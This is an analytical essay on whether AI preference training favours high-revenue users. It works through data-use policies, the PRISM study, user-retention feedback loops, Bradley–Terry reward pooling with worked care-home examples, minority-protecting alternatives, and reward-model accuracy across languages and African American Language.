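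Developers increasingly replace human judges with AI models, which cost far less. Google charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 for each comparison, 1,000 comparisons cost 85 cents. A person paid $28 an hour who made 20 comparisons an hour would cost $1,400 for the same number. If Hausa took three times as many tokens as English, the AI judge would still cost only $2.55, too little to justify leaving the language out.

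The model may not be a good judge of Hausa. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), models revised their answers with and without access to the user's feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges often preferred the worse answer to the corrected one. An AI judge may therefore miss the problem that a Hausa speaker was complaining about.

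AI judges can follow written principles, which lets a small group influence training regardless of how many of its members click or subscribe. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers against a list of principles. These draw on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and some encourage the model to consider non-Western perspectives. For Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. Chalkidis thinks it most likely came from a study in which members of the public said that AI should adapt to people with disabilities. If so, the principle owes more to public consultation than to disabled customers' spending.

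### What free and paying users contribute

The companies' policies on training data are the clearest evidence about revenue weighting at this step, and they go against the simple version of it. The table summarises OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and Google's price list for developers using the Gemini API, which connects other software to the model.

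| Company | Conversations it may use to train or improve its products | Conversations it does not use by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Services for individuals, such as ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex, unless the user opts out | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, and the API |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, if the user agrees | Claude for Work, Government and Education, and the API |
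| Google (Gemini API) | Free tier | Paid tier |

OpenAI was earning most of its revenue from businesses by August 2026, according to its chief financial officer, but by default it does not train on their employees' conversations, so its training data is not weighted by revenue. In the invented user base of 100 million, office workers on their employers' accounts (group C) bring in 56% of the revenue. If the company trained on everyone else's conversations in proportion to usage, the office workers would contribute none of the data, students in middle-income countries (group B) would contribute 68%, and speakers of a large language in poor countries (group A) would contribute 32%.

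Factors other than income also separate the two columns. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its products for universities, teachers and healthcare, whose users may pay little or nothing, but it does train on data from subscribers with personal accounts as well as free users. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed human reviewers to read and annotate what people typed into its unpaid services, but gave users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK the same data protection as paying customers. A student in Lagos could therefore contribute data that a student in Berlin did not, presumably because of European privacy law.

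People who volunteer feedback are an exception. If someone with a personal ChatGPT account has opted out of training and then clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's business users can contribute in the same way, but according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the owner of a company's account can switch off the rating buttons.

Free users do not necessarily have more influence than businesses over what the models become. Businesses want confidentiality, and they can pay for it. Customers of Google's developer service who set up billing and prepay can keep their prompts from being used to improve products. The terms of Google's Gemini Enterprise give businesses the same protection even during a free trial. An AI developer can still learn what businesses want from its sales staff and hire experts to judge the model's answers. It can also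 use free users' conversations to improve products it sells to companies. Anthropic tells consumers that their data will help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, which businesses pay for.

Under these policies, the customers who pay most don't automatically supply most of the data. A company could still decide, after collecting the data, to give more weight to those customers' problems. Testing that would require knowing which conversations a developer selects for training and how many experts it hires for each market.

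### PRISM's broader sample

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to find out what happens when the sample is deliberately broad. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. About 300 were meant to match the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity, and another 300 were meant to match the US population. The researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas for everywhere else, so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not dominate.

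Participants filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to AI models about subjects of their choice, including things they valued and things people in their community disagreed about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale, without guidelines on what a good answer was. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so anyone using it can see whose preferences they are training on and change the mix.

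The mix of participants affected the results. Of the 21 models, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. In another experiment, the researchers drew small groups of participants, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everybody else. Models chosen by 100 white Americans seemed to suit the US population slightly better on average than models chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans, so a company that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. But that panel's choices seemed to suit people who weren't white less well.

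PRISM was also cheap. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so wages for 1,500 people come to about £16,000, or roughly £2 for each of the 8,011 conversations. Even with recruitment fees and the researchers' time, the total is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. If a large developer fails to consult people outside its main markets, cost can't be the reason, at least for people who can answer in English.

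That last condition is a serious limit, because everyone in PRISM spoke English and had an account on a website for paid studies, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. A farmer who speaks only Hausa was not represented in PRISM or among the annotators of 2022. The models compared in PRISM are also several generations old, so their rankings are only of historical interest, but changing the sample would probably still affect how newer models rank.

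### How a badly served group drops out of the data

Data from users has a problem that hired samples like PRISM avoid, which is that people who dislike a product stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what this does to a system that its developer keeps retraining on its current users. For each group,

*next period's users = current users × share who stay + new arrivals*

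The share who stay depends on how well the system works for that group.

Suppose an assistant has 900 majority users and 100 minority users. Each period, it loses 10% of its majority users and 30% of its minority users, and gains 90 majority users and 10 minority users. The majority stays at 900, because 90 people leave and 90 join. The minority falls to 80 after one period and 66 after two. It eventually levels off at about 33 users, because 30% of 33 is about 10, the number who join each period.

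| Period | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share | Share of all users who leave next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 900 | 80 | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 900 | 66 | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 900 | 45 | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 900 | 35 | 3.8% | 10.8% |
| Long run | 900 | 33 | 3.6% | 10.7% |

The minority still makes up 10% of the people who try the assistant, but only 3.6% of those whose clicks and conversations the company can train on, even though the assistant gets no worse. If the company retrains on its remaining users and the minority's loss rate rises to 50%, the minority shrinks to 20 people, or 2.2% of users.

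The last column can mislead the company. Fewer of its users leave each period, which looks like an improvement, but no one's experience has got better. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy, which can rise overall as a badly served minority drops out of the average.

This can happen even to a group that isn't small at first. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size that the system initially served about equally well. By chance, one group became slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. The system minimised its average error and neither group was worth more money, so a shrinking minority is not by itself evidence of revenue weighting.

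They also tried a real task, training software that suggests the next word as a person types on tweets in varying mixtures of African-American English and standard American English. Then 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each copied ten tweets in one of the dialects and said whether they would keep using the software. Hashimoto and colleagues put these answers into the formula to estimate how the user base would change. With ordinary training, about 70% of the people assigned to the minority dialect would have stayed. Giving extra weight to the examples the system handles worst raised this to 85%, though the other group did slightly worse. This method did not require data on which group each person belonged to. But the workers were copying other people's tweets, and they might not have done what they said they would.

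There seems to be no direct evidence of this loop in AI assistants, since developers do not publish how many users they keep in each language. The loop may be weaker in assistants than in the model because they learn most of a language from text written elsewhere, and a developer can hire annotators who speak it even if no customers do. A new version of an assistant may also serve a group much better than the old one without any feedback from that group, and some of the people who left may come back.

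Many people who give up on an assistant in their own language may switch to English instead of leaving. Suppose that 20 of the 30 minority users who give up in the first period do this. The company then loses only 10 of its 100 minority users, the same 10% as in the majority, so comparing retention rates would show no problem. The number writing in the minority language would still fall as fast as before. The people who switched would be giving feedback on English answers, and the company could easily mistake them for satisfied English speakers. How common this is remains unknown, but a company could get a rough idea by asking users which language they would rather write in, or by checking how many people with phones set to Hausa talk to the assistant in English.

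## How pooled preferences weight majorities and minorities

When people stop using an assistant or switch to English, their group supplies fewer of the preference comparisons the developer trains on. How much this reduces the group's influence depends on the training method. The standard method, which trains the assistant with a single reward model, can turn a small change in a group's share of the data into a large change in what the assistant writes.

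### One reward for everyone

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. Each answer has a reward, r, and the chance that a person prefers answer X to answer Y depends only on the difference between their rewards:

*P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X)))*

When two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, it wins 95%.

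The developer doesn't know the rewards, so it looks for the ones that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose a share p of the comparisons between X and Y favour X, and the model predicts a share P. The logarithm of the likelihood, per comparison, is

*p · log P + (1 − p) · log(1 − P)*

The likelihood is highest when P equals p, so the best gap between the two rewards is log(p / (1 − p)). A real reward model is a neural network that learns to score millions of answers at once, including ones nobody has judged, but it maximises the same likelihood.

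Nothing in the formula depends on who made each comparison. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that fitting one reward therefore averages the groups' preferences:

*p = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …*

Here s₁ is the first group's share of the comparisons, and p₁ is how often its members prefer X. Revenue matters only if it affects how many comparisons a group supplies. A group with a small share has little influence, whether the company didn't recruit its members, they stopped giving feedback, or there were never many of them.

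Pooling does the most harm when the question gives the reward model no information about which group the user belongs to. The model can learn to score Hausa answers differently from English ones, but an English question about family duties doesn't reveal the user's religion. Pooling is therefore probably a bigger problem for people with minority values than for speakers of less-served languages, whose main problem is that few comparisons exist in their languages.

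Because the rewards are only estimates, the developer also penalises the assistant during training for drifting too far from the starting model. Training maximises

*average reward − λ × distance from the starting model*

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ is the penalty weight. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the solution: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ). For two answers, this means

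*new odds of X = old odds of X × (p / (1 − p))^(1/λ)*

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training raises the odds in the comparisons to the tenth power, which greatly widens a narrow lead.

### A worked example

Suppose many people ask an assistant whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. Answer X starts from the costs and benefits for everyone involved, and answer Y starts from the duty to look after one's parents. A majority group supplies 85% of the comparisons and prefers X 60% of the time. A minority supplies 15% and prefers Y 95% of the time. The share of all comparisons that favour X is

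*0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 51.75%*

X's reward is therefore higher by log(0.5175 / 0.4825) = 0.07. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the trained assistant gives X about twice as often as Y.

Now suppose the company collects comparisons in proportion to revenue, and the minority supplies only 3% of them because it brings in little revenue. Although nobody's preferences have changed, the share favouring X rises by less than seven points, to 58.35%, and the odds become about 29 to 1.

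| Minority's share of comparisons | Comparisons favouring X | How often the trained assistant gives X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 43.5% | 7% |
| 15% | 51.75% | 67% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 86% |
| 3% | 58.35% | 97% |
| 0% | 60% | 98% |

When the minority supplies 3% of comparisons, the result is almost the same as if it supplied none. A heavier penalty would reduce X's lead. With a weight of 1, the odds for X would be 1.07 to 1 when the minority supplies 15% of comparisons and 1.4 to 1 when it supplies 3%. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave Y three times as often as X, then with the lighter penalty Y would still lead by 1.5 to 1 after training with a minority share of 15%, but X would lead by almost 10 to 1 with a share of 3%. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the rewards. With enough judges per pair,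 a 51.75% preference for X would then be recorded as 100%.

X is not necessarily the better answer for users on average. To estimate how much each group cares, one can apply the Bradley–Terry formula to it separately. The majority's 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.405 in favour of X, and the minority's 95% to a gap of 2.944 in favour of Y. If the groups make up 85% and 15% of users, the average gap is

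*0.85 × 0.405 − 0.15 × 2.944 = −0.097*

so Y is slightly better on average. Pooling picks X because each comparison counts once, however strongly the person feels. Even if the minority chose Y every time, 51% of comparisons would favour X. Y is better on average once the minority exceeds 12% of users, but it wins the pooled count only if the minority supplies more than 18% of the comparisons.

This calculation assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone. If a unit meant less than 78% as much to the minority as to the majority, X would be better on average. The calculation also treats consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling, but people who choose the same answer 95% of the time may just be more careful judges. Finally, it assumes that everyone in a group feels the same. A 60% preference for X could come from a group whose members all lean slightly towards it, or from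 one where 60% love it and 40% hate it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which answer has the higher average utility. It illustrates the problem with a hypothetical company that sells a college admissions assistant and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. Most students gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

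### When there are more than two answers

With three or more answers, the majority's favourite does not always get the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to another answer drawn at random.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the best fit, the answer with the higher reward always has the higher Borda count. At that fit, an answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer any score. With a less flexible model, an answer that everybody prefers can end up with the lower reward.

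*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) illustrates the Borda count with five people choosing a colour. Three prefer blue to red and red to green, while two prefer red to green and green to blue. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red wins seven pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest reward. The two people get their favourite because the other three rank it second. Pooling can therefore help a minority whose favourite most people find acceptable. It most disadvantages a group whose preferred answer the majority dislikes.

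The set of candidates also affects the result. Green is nobody's first choice, but without it blue would beat red by three votes to two. Candidate answers often come from the developer's own model, so the kinds of answer it tends to write can change which one wins. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide which answers count as close.

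Training towards a single winner can also discard answers that people would have accepted. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked AI answers as acceptable or not. There were 107 questions with three answers each, and three people judged each question. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each approved by two or more judges. For example, an assistant asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably say 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The answer listed third was the single winner for only 14 questions but had majority approval for 73. Approval from two of three judges is weak evidence of wide support, but it suggests that losing answers are often good.

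### What happens as a group's share shrinks

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the reward that a group gets from a shared assistant with what it would get from an assistant trained for that group alone. They call their theorem an impossibility result, because it shows that training on one reward must leave a distinctive group with a shortfall. The shortfall is at least a constant times

*ε × (1 − η) / λ²*

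where η is the group's share of the data and λ is again the penalty weight. The number ε measures how much more the group's preferences differ from those of some other group than the remaining groups' preferences do. Cutting a group's share from 15% to 3% raises this minimum by only 14%, but the actual shortfall can grow much more.

They also ran an experiment in which GPT-4 played two groups of users with different preferences. The researchers trained one reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences and checked how often it predicted each group's choices. Random guessing would be right half the time.

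| Majority to minority users in the data | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy had already occurred when the majority was twice its size. Shrinking the minority from a third of the data to an eleventh lowered its accuracy by only seven more points. If real data behave similarly, revenue weighting does the most harm to a group that it turns from a majority into a minority. In the invented user base, this happens to the speakers of a large language, who are 70% of users but bring in 14% of revenue. A group that is already small has less accuracy to lose, although training can still magnify the small differences in reward.

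The researchers then trained assistants on these rewards, starting from Tulu2-7B, a small open-weight model. With ten majority users for every minority user, the minority preferred the trained assistant to the original only about 45% of the time in all three pairs of groups they tried, so training had apparently made the assistant slightly worse for them. However, GPT-4 judged these preferences on just 50 prompts, and no real users took part.

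In another simulation, Berber and Oğuztüzün (*Who Benefits from Alignment?*) trained a model on the pooled choices of 5,000 simulated Americans, who each made ten comparisons. Answers improved slightly more for educated people, but income had no significant effect. Since everyone supplied the same amount of data, the income result is what one would expect if revenue affects the outcome only through a group's share of the data. However, simulated people may not disagree in the ways that real people do.

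### How much value the comparisons can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly training on comparisons can serve users on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. They assume each person values each answer between 0 and 1, so they too treat utilities as comparable. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

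If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, however many people take part. The proof relies on a minority with intense preferences. In an example with β = 5, about 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every answer beats every other answer half the time, so the comparisons provide no basis for choosing A. But A's average value is 0.20 and each other answer's is 0.08, so an assistant that doesn't choose A gives users about 40% of the value it could have.

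The standard method can do worse than this. If nothing limits how far the assistant can drift from the starting model, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most a multiple of β². With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, it has no upper bound.

In the exponential example, the majority suffers. Nearly all comparisons involve a third answer that the starting model hardly ever writes, so the fitted rewards rank the other two answers wrongly, and training selects the one that only a tiny minority values. Gölz and colleagues built these examples as worst cases and do not estimate how often similar failures happen in practice.

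### Counting some comparisons more than others

The simplest remedy is to reweight the data. If a group makes up 15% of users but supplies 3% of comparisons, the developer can count each of its comparisons five times and each of the majority's slightly less than once. In the care-home example, this brings the share for X back to 51.75%. X still wins because weighting by headcount ignores how strongly people feel. Y would win only if the minority had more than 18% of the weight, and the comparisons can't justify giving it that much. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each way of combining preferences reflects different moral priorities, so accurate predictions are not enough to justify one in high-stakes settings.

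Reweighting also requires knowing which group each comparison came from, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this information is often missing. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two linked comparisons from each person are enough to infer the mix of preferences in a population and how strong those preferences are.

Asking people how strongly they feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can remove this incentive by counting only which answer each person prefers, but this again leaves out how strongly they feel.

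A developer can also change the weights by choosing whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use AI models to predict each person's choices, then spend a limited budget asking people directly where an answer would help most. They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. They also prove that suitable weights can prevent this.

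In experiments with simulated people, using true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between training only on guessed labels and training only on true ones. The method gives priority to people whom the guesses represent badly and to any group the developer designates. In the experiments, that group was a random tenth of the people, but a company could just as easily designate its best customers.

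### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the assistant to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. At each step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the assistant to raise it. In their simulations, the minority preferred the resulting assistant to the original 56–60% of the time, up from about 45% with the most lopsided data. The majority lost at most about one point compared with its best result under a single reward.

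That is a large gain with little loss, but it depends on the groups wanting compatible things. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the assistant learned to write reviews that were both positive and short.

In the care-home example, the two groups want incompatible answers, and the result depends on where zero is set on each group's reward scale, which is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all of the minority's rewards changes none of the model's predictions, but it can change which group counts as worst off. If each group's reward for its less preferred answer is set to zero, the majority can gain at most 0.405 and the minority at most 2.944, so the assistant must give X 88% of the time for both groups to get the same average reward. If zero is instead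 the midpoint between each group's rewards for the two answers, the assistant gives each answer half the time.

A more serious objection is that a group of fifty people counts as much as a group of fifty million. A few people who strongly object to an answer can therefore block what almost everyone else wants, and so can every additional group that the developer recognises. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes the extreme case in resource allocation, where the minimum welfare is zero if one person's welfare is zero, regardless of how everyone else is doing.

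Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The formula does not distinguish a religious minority from a group that wants help harassing its neighbours.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. For example, if the majority prefers X and a minority prefers Y, a developer could guarantee the minority 30% of what it would gain from always getting Y by having the assistant give Y three times in ten and X otherwise. Someone still has to set the limit and decide which groups it protects.

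### Separate rewards and random answers

A developer can fit a separate reward model to each group instead of averaging their preferences. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, an algorithm can start with two reward models, assign each person to the one that better predicts their choices, refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, but the training data came from only 60 users in two equal groups. A group that makes up 3% of users would be harder to find, because splitting the majority in two might improve the predictions more than separating out the minority. Each additional reward model also adds the fixed cost of its own data and tests.

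Just detecting disagreement is cheaper. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. They mixed comparisons about which answer was more helpful with comparisons about which was less harmful, without labelling which was which. The answers themselves could explain a 0.53 share of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. A developer could use the width of the predicted range to find questions on which people disagree, but would still have to decide how to answer them.

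Separate rewards also don't settle what the assistant should write when it doesn't know who is asking. It could show several answers, adapt to each user, or choose among answers at random. A maximal lottery chooses at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities would beat in a majority vote. If one majority prefers red to blue, another prefers blue to green, and a third prefers green to red, the lottery can choose each colour a third of the time.

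Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as a target for alignment and show that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates them. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about β/2, with or without a limit on drift.

However, maximal lotteries protect minorities poorly. When one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. In the five-person example it picks blue, so the two people don't get the red that the standard method would have given them. In the care-home example it picks X every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a penalty for drift, both the standard method and Nash learning give everything to a group with barely more than half the votes.

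Kim and colleagues propose instead giving each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. If each comparison in the care-home example came from a different person with a settled view, the assistant would give X 51.75% of the time. That share would rise to 58.35% if the minority supplied only 3% of the comparisons. Collecting data in proportion to revenue would thus shift the answers by less than seven points, whereas under the standard method it raises the share of X from 67% to 97%. With more than two answers, pairwise comparisons do not always reveal how many people rank each one first, so the method has to work with the range of shares that fit the data.

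People who ask for advice may not want a random answer, though. Someone from the minority would get Y less than half the time, just as often as someone from the majority, and would have no way of knowing when. Proportional answers would be worse still on questions of fact or safety. An assistant should not give the wrong dose of a medicine one time in ten because a tenth of the judges preferred it.

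## How fine-tuning effort is spread across languages and dialects

Developers fine-tune assistants on far more material in English than in Hausa, but the largest companies don't reveal how uneven the split is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many example answers and comparisons they use in each language, how many people write and judge them, or how many hours and dollars this takes. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that developers don't even routinely list the languages a model supports. Anthropic's public summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, describes the data for initial training as "large, diverse datasets". *Aya Dataset* (2024) puts the English share of the fine-tuning data for Llama 2, an older Meta model, at 90%.

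In February 2026, Anthropic reported that six months earlier it had begun a company-wide effort to improve its training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi and Malayalam, but it has not said how large the effort is. The company linked this work to its expansion into India, and Built In's *Anthropic Opens Bengaluru Office to Strengthen Indian Language Capabilities, Partnerships* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue there had doubled since October 2025. This fits the revenue-weighting claim, but weighting by headcount would also have favoured India, where more than a billion people speak one of the country's major languages. Anthropic seems to have chosen a country rather than worked down a list of the world's largest languages, since Malayalam has fewer than half as many speakers as Hausa.

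Publicly funded developers disclose more. *Apertus* (2025) lists the datasets that researchers at Swiss public universities used to fine-tune an open model. The roughly 4.2 million examples include 46,170 in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak, and a dedicated set of 7,339 in African languages. That is about three Romansh examples for every four speakers. Even if the African set had been entirely in Hausa, it would have come to one example for every 13,000 speakers. (Another 884,000 examples came from Wikipedia articles in many languages.)

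Subscriptions from Romansh speakers could never cover the cost of the work on Romansh. National policy is a better explanation, since Romansh is one of Switzerland's four national languages. But a study that compared only income and effort would count Romansh, like Icelandic, as support for the revenue-weighting claim, because its speakers are rich and it received a lot of attention.

### What Aya's examples cost

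Aya, a project by the AI company Cohere's research lab, is the best-documented attempt to collect fine-tuning data in many languages. Over about a year, 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries wrote or edited 204,114 examples in 65 languages. They earned points on a leaderboard instead of wages. *Aya Model* (2024) describes such data as far more expensive to collect than data assembled automatically.

Even so, paying the writers would have been affordable. If each example took 15 minutes and writers earned $28 an hour, wages for the whole dataset would have been about $1.4 million, or $22,000 per language. Recruitment, checking and software would add to this, but the total could still be far below the $2 million per language in the earlier profit example. Peppin and colleagues also found that mixing human, machine-translated and AI-generated examples worked better than using human examples alone,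 which lowers the cost further.

The Aya project also faced obstacles other than money. Its Burmese team began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out. Power cuts ended some volunteers' video calls early. Wolof was not on the original list of languages, but its speakers contributed so much that the organisers added it to the dataset. Wolof then had to be left out of the Aya model because it was not among the languages the model was trained on.

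The volunteers' effort did not follow income. The original list of 101 languages included 14 African ones, but Africa supplied 27.4% of contributions. Europe, with 42 languages, supplied less than 13.8%. *Aya Dataset* suggests people may have contributed more when they believed existing technology served their language badly. But volunteers cannot guarantee balance within a language. A few people often wrote most of the examples in a language, so the French data could reflect France and neglect Québec and Senegal.

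### When training in one language helps another

A company may not need to pay to fine-tune a model separately in every language. Models represent much of a text's meaning in the same way whatever language it is in, so training a model in English to follow instructions or decline a request can also change how it behaves in French. The company then needs French data mainly where a good French answer differs from a good English one, such as on tenancy law or how to address a stranger.

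Reward models are also less accurate outside English. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated about 2,900 English comparisons into 23 languages and checked how often various models gave the better answer the higher score. Compared with English, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for general-purpose assistants acting as judges and by more than 8% for models trained specifically on preferences. GPT-4 Turbo was right 85.2% of the time in French and 81.9% in Persian, its worst language. The ten best models lost about 2 points on reasoning questions, their smallest loss, and close to 6 points on chat and safety.

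A modest amount of targeted training can raise accuracy further. The best model in *mR3* (2025), trained on judgments in many languages, averaged 85.0% across four tests, narrowly beating its teacher model, which was up to nine times larger. But results depend on how languages are matched in the training data. *CroCo* (2026) trained assistants on pairs of answers in different languages. Results were best when the question was in the same language as the preferred answer. Matching the question to the rejected answer instead lowered scores by up to 4.7 points in French.

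None of the 23 languages in Gureja's test has as little available text as Hausa or Igbo. Carry-over to a second language depends on the model having already learned that language reasonably well, and the results are much worse for languages like Hausa and Igbo.

### Near-chance accuracy and generous scores

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues argued in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (ICML 2026) that reward models are right only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance. Training an assistant on such scores would teach it nothing useful.

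In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) started with LLaMA-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, and a public set of English comparisons between better and worse answers. They machine-translated the comparisons into nine other languages and trained one reward model on all ten. Its accuracy averaged 63.3% in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and 49.4% in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu.

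The fine-tuning data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of comparisons cannot explain the difference. Shen and colleagues blame the small amount of text in low-resource languages during initial training. To test this, they fine-tuned a version of the model that had been trained on more multilingual text. The share of harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not shrink.

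Poor translation could also be responsible. If software garbles both answers when translating them into Kamba, no reward model can identify the better one, and Gureja and colleagues found that reward models did better with better translations. Lucas and colleagues write that the figure needs independent replication. They also write that the problem persists at any model size, but Shen's reward model was built on a single small model. The figure is good evidence that equal amounts of translated data do not guarantee equal results, but weak evidence about the reward models that companies use in 2026.

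Testing whether a reward model gives the better of two answers in the same language a higher score can also miss differences in how it scores each language. If a model adds three points to every Ukrainian answer, the better of two Ukrainian answers still gets the higher score. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models and AI judges the same content in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest.

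The extra points matter when a developer accepts answers that score above a fixed cut-off. With the same cut-off for every language, one reward model accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although it picked the better of two answers 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Poor Ukrainian answers could therefore pass a filter that stops the same answers in English. The models tended to give higher scores when their uncertainty about the text was greater, but this explained only part of the difference between languages. The Apertus team's training method should largely avoid the problem because it ranks answers to the same question instead of using their raw scores.

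### African American Language

A dialect of English makes a useful comparison because training on large amounts of English already covers most of its words and grammar. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They used rules of grammar and pronunciation to convert 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, from white mainstream English into the dialect. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the dialect. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models.

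The reward models also steered conversations towards mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to answer speakers of African American Language in mainstream English. Some speakers might want that, and Mire and colleagues say researchers need to ask them.

It is less certain that the dialect itself lowers the models' scores. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher when rules had produced the dialect text, but speakers had rated text converted by such rules as only moderately natural. In 2,365 pairs where people had written both versions, nine models significantly favoured African American Language and six favoured mainstream English.

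Lucas and colleagues found larger gaps in software that flags harmful content. Across 20 such classifiers, accuracy averaged 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% in 50 other English dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and almost closed the gap, although the classifiers still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects. The size of the improvement suggests that the gap existed mainly because too little effort had gone into fine-tuning on dialects. Lucas and colleagues, however, take the remaining gap as evidence that fine-tuning can't make up for what initial training left out.

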